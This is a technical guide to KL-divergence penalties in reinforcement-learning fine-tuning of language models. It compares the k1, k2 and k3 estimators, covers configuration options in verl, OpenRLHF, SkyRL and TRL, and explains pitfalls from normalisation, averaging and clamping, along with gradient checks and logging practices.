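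Lambert describes TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal over many turns. A small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0). Instability appeared in conversations with more than ten assistant turns but not in those with fewer than five. Lambert attributes it to the growing difference between the policy being trained and the version that generated the samples, which a penalty towards the original model doesn't directly limit. The training methods for GLM-5 and Kimi instead exclude tokens from the update when these two versions assign them very different probabilities.

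## Which configuration should one use, and how can it be checked?

If a program checks the answers, training without a KL penalty is a reasonable starting point. It sacrifices little measured accuracy and saves memory, because the software doesn't need to load a reference model. A penalty is worth adding if training is unstable, or if the policy has to keep qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as style or variety. It is also more useful with a learned reward model, whose errors the policy can exploit.

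Which penalty to try depends mainly on where the samples come from:

| Training | KL penalty to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | k1 in the reward | Noisy for long responses |
| On-policy, penalty in the loss | k2 | Ignores each token's effect on later tokens |
| Several updates per batch, or asynchronous | k1 in the reward, or w·k3 in the loss | Neither gives the exact gradient for whole responses |
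| Distillation | k1 in the reward, with a baseline | Needs noise reduction |
| Deliberate forward-KL penalty | k3 in the loss | Depends on rare samples, and keeps wrong answers alive too |

### Reasons for each choice

*A Comedy of Estimators* recommends using unbiased gradients by default, which for a single KL term means putting k1 in the reward. Its experiments support this, although differences in penalty strength may explain much of the advantage that k1 in the reward shows over k3 in the loss.

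The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that updates that do not follow the gradient of any function are "a recipe for instability", since there is no quantity that they steadily reduce. This concern applies to any per-token loss, including k2 as well as k3, because such a loss treats the preceding text as fixed even though the policy wrote it. Its updates therefore generally do not follow the gradient of a single function of the parameters. Since k3 in the loss trained stably in the paper's own runs, the argument is a reason for caution but doesn't predict failure.

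Liu and colleagues accept either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss. k2 is easier to add to GRPO because reward normalisation doesn't affect it and clipping doesn't zero its gradient.

For training on older samples, Zhang et al. and *DeepSeek-V3.2* support multiplying k3 by the importance weight w and differentiating the product. But using k1 in the reward has more direct experimental support in asynchronous training. *A Comedy of Estimators* did not include w·k3 in its training runs, so its results don't show which of the two is better.

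In distillation, Tang and Munos got the best results from the whole-response gradient with noise reduction, and k3 in the loss did poorly.

Someone who wants more entropy should first try a larger β with a correct gradient. Switching to k3 in the loss is less reliable because the two studies that measured entropy disagree about its effect. The forward KL is more clearly useful when rewards are graded and the policy should keep answers that score slightly below the best. Raising entropy above the reference model's level requires another method, such as an entropy bonus with an adaptive coefficient.

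### Library settings

The appendix of *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings for using k1 in the reward in the open-source libraries verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. The list dates from December 2025, and one of its entries no longer works.

For verl, the settings are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. Both still appear in verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated on 1 October 2026. By default, verl applies no KL penalty in the reward or the loss. If enabled, the reward penalty defaults to k1 and the loss penalty to k3.

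The option names in verl make it easy to choose the wrong estimator. The value `kl` means k1, which is the right choice for `kl_penalty` in the reward but has no average effect on-policy as `kl_loss_type` in the loss. The sample configuration splits a batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, which gives four updates per batch, as in the Qwen runs that collapsed with k1 in the loss. The value `low_var_kl` means k3, which trains stably in the loss but caused collapse in the reward.

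Adding a plus sign to the loss type, as in k3+, makes verl use the gradient of k2. This is the simplest way to correct an existing on-policy configuration with k3 in the loss. A developer should also avoid enabling the reward and loss penalties together with their presets, because k1 in the reward would contribute a reverse-KL gradient and k3 in the loss a forward-KL one.

The December list recommends selecting k1 in OpenRLHF and omitting the option that moves the penalty into the loss. This advice still holds, but the option names have changed. The *RL Training Guide* warns that the old single-level options no longer work and links to a migration guide for version 0.10.2. *Common CLI Options* now lists the KL settings under `--algo.kl`, so a developer would put k1 in the reward by using `--algo.kl.estimator k1` and omitting `--algo.kl.use_loss`.

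OpenRLHF also publishes an example command for Qwen3-4B-Thinking that puts k2 in the loss with β = 0.00001. The penalty is probably too weak to have much effect, since a tenfold change in a token's probability changes its advantage by only 0.000023. The choice of k2 matches the advice of Liu and colleagues, and Kezhao Liu's online version of their argument links to code submitted to OpenRLHF.

For SkyRL, the December settings are `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"`. It is worth confirming them against the installed version, given how soon OpenRLHF's names changed.

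TRL, Hugging Face's training library, is not in that list. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, written when version 1.6.0 was the latest stable release, gives a default β of 0 and cites Open-Reasoner-Zero and similar work as the reason. If β is above 0, the trainer uses k3 in the loss. The option `use_bias_correction_kl`, off by default, multiplies the estimate by w, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The recipes for reproducing published methods in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* set β to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and to 0 for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one importance weight per response.

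Thinking Machines also gives a default β of 0 for its training service, Tinker, and a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for those who want a penalty. Prime-RL, which *A Comedy of Estimators* used for its asynchronous runs, appeared to have removed its KL loss by December 2025. A developer who uses one of these libraries and calls the method "GRPO" may therefore be training without the KL term in GRPO's published objective.

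### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

When the KL estimate is part of a GRPO reward and every response in a group earns the same task reward, normalisation cancels β, as explained earlier. For example, suppose four correct responses have total log-ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 nats, and β = 0.001. After subtracting the mean, the largest penalty is 0.00015. Dividing by the standard deviation increases it to 1.34, about 9,000 times larger.

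The experiments behind the recommendation of k1 in the reward did not have this problem. *A Comedy of Estimators* used a leave-one-out baseline for its on-policy runs and Dr. GRPO for its asynchronous ones, and neither divides by the group's standard deviation. Its results therefore don't show that k1 in the reward works well in standard GRPO.

The safest fix is to turn off division by the standard deviation, or to subtract the penalty after normalising the task reward, as Yao and colleagues do. The division can be turned off with `no_std_norm` in OpenRLHF and `scale_rewards="none"` in TRL. Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends on the raw rewards, so the learning rate may need adjusting. TRL can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This limits the problem as long as the batch contains both right and wrong answers, because their different task rewards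 keep the divisor from becoming tiny.

### Averaging over tokens or responses

TRL's original `grpo` loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. In a batch with one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, each token of the short response counts nine times as much as each token of the long one, so the same departure from the reference model affects the update nine times as much if it occurs in the short response. The reward term is weighted the same way, so the balance between reward and penalty on any single token doesn't change, but long responses influence the policy less than they would if all tokens had equal weight.

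The default in Hugging Face's TRL, `dapo`, divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, so all tokens count equally. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to its settings and metrics, also gives a token average as the default. TRL's `dr_grpo` option instead divides by a constant, usually the maximum response length. This also weights all tokens equally, and it keeps the scale of the loss from changing with the response lengths in each batch.

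The choice of average also affects the logged KL. If the short response averages 0.01 nats per token and the long one 0.05, the average over responses is 0.030 and the average over tokens is 0.046. Two libraries could therefore report different KL values for the same samples.

Averaging the log-ratios over tokens is more harmful when the penalty is in the reward. Suppose a response has a total log-ratio of 20 nats over 500 tokens and β = 0.05. Summing the log-ratios, which is required for the correct whole-response gradient, gives a penalty of 1 point, whereas averaging them gives 0.002. Averaging also rewards length, because the policy could halve the penalty by adding 500 tokens to which both models assign the same probability.

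### Clamping k3

Some code clamps k3 to a maximum value so that one rare token cannot dominate a batch. If k3 is in the loss, clamping also removes its gradient for every token above the limit, because the clamped value is constant.

With a limit of 10, k3 reaches the clamp when a token is about 14 times less probable under the policy than under the reference model. The penalty still pushes a sampled token strongly back up when it is 13 times less probable, with a weight of −12, but has no effect at 14 times. The clamp therefore removes the correction for the tokens whose probability has fallen furthest below the reference.

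The clamp can greatly weaken k3 when the policy has collapsed. For the earlier policy with probabilities of 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001, it cuts k3's average push on the third token's logit from 0.20 per unit step to 0.00005, which is less than the correct penalty's 0.0008. Someone who chose k3 as a forward-KL penalty to preserve rare tokens would lose that benefit without seeing any change in the configuration file.

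Clamping the k3 value doesn't affect the gradient of `k3+`, which comes from k2. It still makes the logged divergence too low.

### Checking the gradient

A three-token policy is small enough to check against an exact answer. The earlier example works well, with policy probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

1. Store the logarithms of the policy's probabilities as three trainable logits, and set β to 1.
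2. Compute Σ π log(π/π_ref) over all three tokens and differentiate it. The exact reverse-KL gradient is (0.190, −0.136, −0.054).
3. Draw 100,000 tokens from the policy and pass them through the library's own KL code with a task reward of zero. Turn off reward normalisation and gradient clipping for now.
4. Average the gradient of the loss over all the samples, before the optimiser uses it, and compare its signs and sizes with the exact answer.

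With this many samples, the estimators discussed here have a standard error of at most about 0.004 on any logit. The gradient with respect to the first logit distinguishes the most common configurations. A value near 0.190 is correct, 0.400 indicates k3 in the loss, zero indicates k1 in the loss, and −0.210 indicates k3 in the reward.

If all three numbers are off by the same factor, the cause is probably the averaging or the baseline. For example, with groups of eight, subtracting a group mean that includes the sample itself multiplies the average gradient by 7/8, which gives 0.166 on the first logit. This scaling is harmless because the reward's gradient shrinks by the same factor.

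The developer can then turn the other features back on one at a time. With group normalisation and a task reward of zero, the gradient should stop depending on β, which exposes the problem described above. To test for a clamp, the developer can use the policy with probabilities 0.9998, 0.0001 and 0.0001. Random sampling would rarely produce the last two tokens, so it is better to compute the gradient once for each token and weight the three results by their probabilities.

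Off-policy code needs a separate test, which draws tokens from an older policy with probabilities of 0.8, 0.14 and 0.06 but takes the gradient with respect to the current policy's logits. A correct KL term still gives a gradient of 0.190 for the first logit. k3 gives 0.868 if the code omits the importance weight and 0.400 if it detaches the weight. This test is useful for TRL's `use_bias_correction_kl` because Hugging Face describes multiplying by the weight but doesn't say whether the software differentiates it.

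Testing whether the penalty accounts for later tokens requires responses of at least two tokens. Suppose each response begins with A or B, with probability ½ each under both models. After A, the models have the same next-token distribution. After B, they have the two distributions over three tokens from the main check. The whole-response gradient for B's logit is 0.094, because choosing B leads to a divergence of 0.377 nats. Any per-token loss gives that logit an average gradient of zero, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token.

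### What to log

k3 is a good choice for measuring the divergence while the policy stays close to the reference model, even if another estimator supplies the gradient. If the policy may have collapsed, summing over the full vocabulary is safer, since a batch without rare tokens makes k3 too low.

PyTorch's k3 function takes two sets of log-probabilities, and their order determines the direction of the divergence. Swapping them in the three-token example gives an average of 0.266 nats instead of the correct 0.377. The result is still positive and plausible, so the mistake would be hard to notice on a graph.

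Plotting entropy on the same graph is useful because policies with the same KL can have very different entropies. Hugging Face's TRL trainer logs average token entropy, but it logs KL only when β is above zero. Someone training without a penalty has to measure KL separately, for example from saved checkpoints. In verl, the entropy calculation is off by default. The fraction of responses in groups with identical rewards is also worth recording, since normalisation can inflate a KL penalty in those groups. TRL logs this fraction as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

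A low, steady KL curve doesn't show that the gradient is correct. When sampling is on-policy, k3, w·k3 and `k3+` have the same value for every sample, so their readings would be identical for a given policy. But k3 in the loss gives a forward-KL gradient, while the other two give a reverse-KL gradient. The curve can also stay low for reasons unrelated to the penalty, such as a small learning rate, clipped updates or rewards that have stopped improving.

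One can partly test whether the penalty is working by comparing runs at zero β, the chosen β and twice the chosen β. If the curves differ only by noise, the penalty has little effect at that strength. If the KL falls as β rises, the penalty is restraining the policy, but it may be using the wrong divergence. Only the gradient check can distinguish the right divergence from the wrong one.

Anyone reporting an experiment should give the estimator, whether it was used in the reward or the loss, and β. They should also give the normalisation, the method of averaging, any clamp and the number of updates per batch, because each can change the strength of the penalty. These settings should be written out even if they are defaults, because a default can be ambiguous. For the penalty in the reward, verl's documentation gives β as 0.005 in the sample configuration and as 0.001 in the explanation below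 it.
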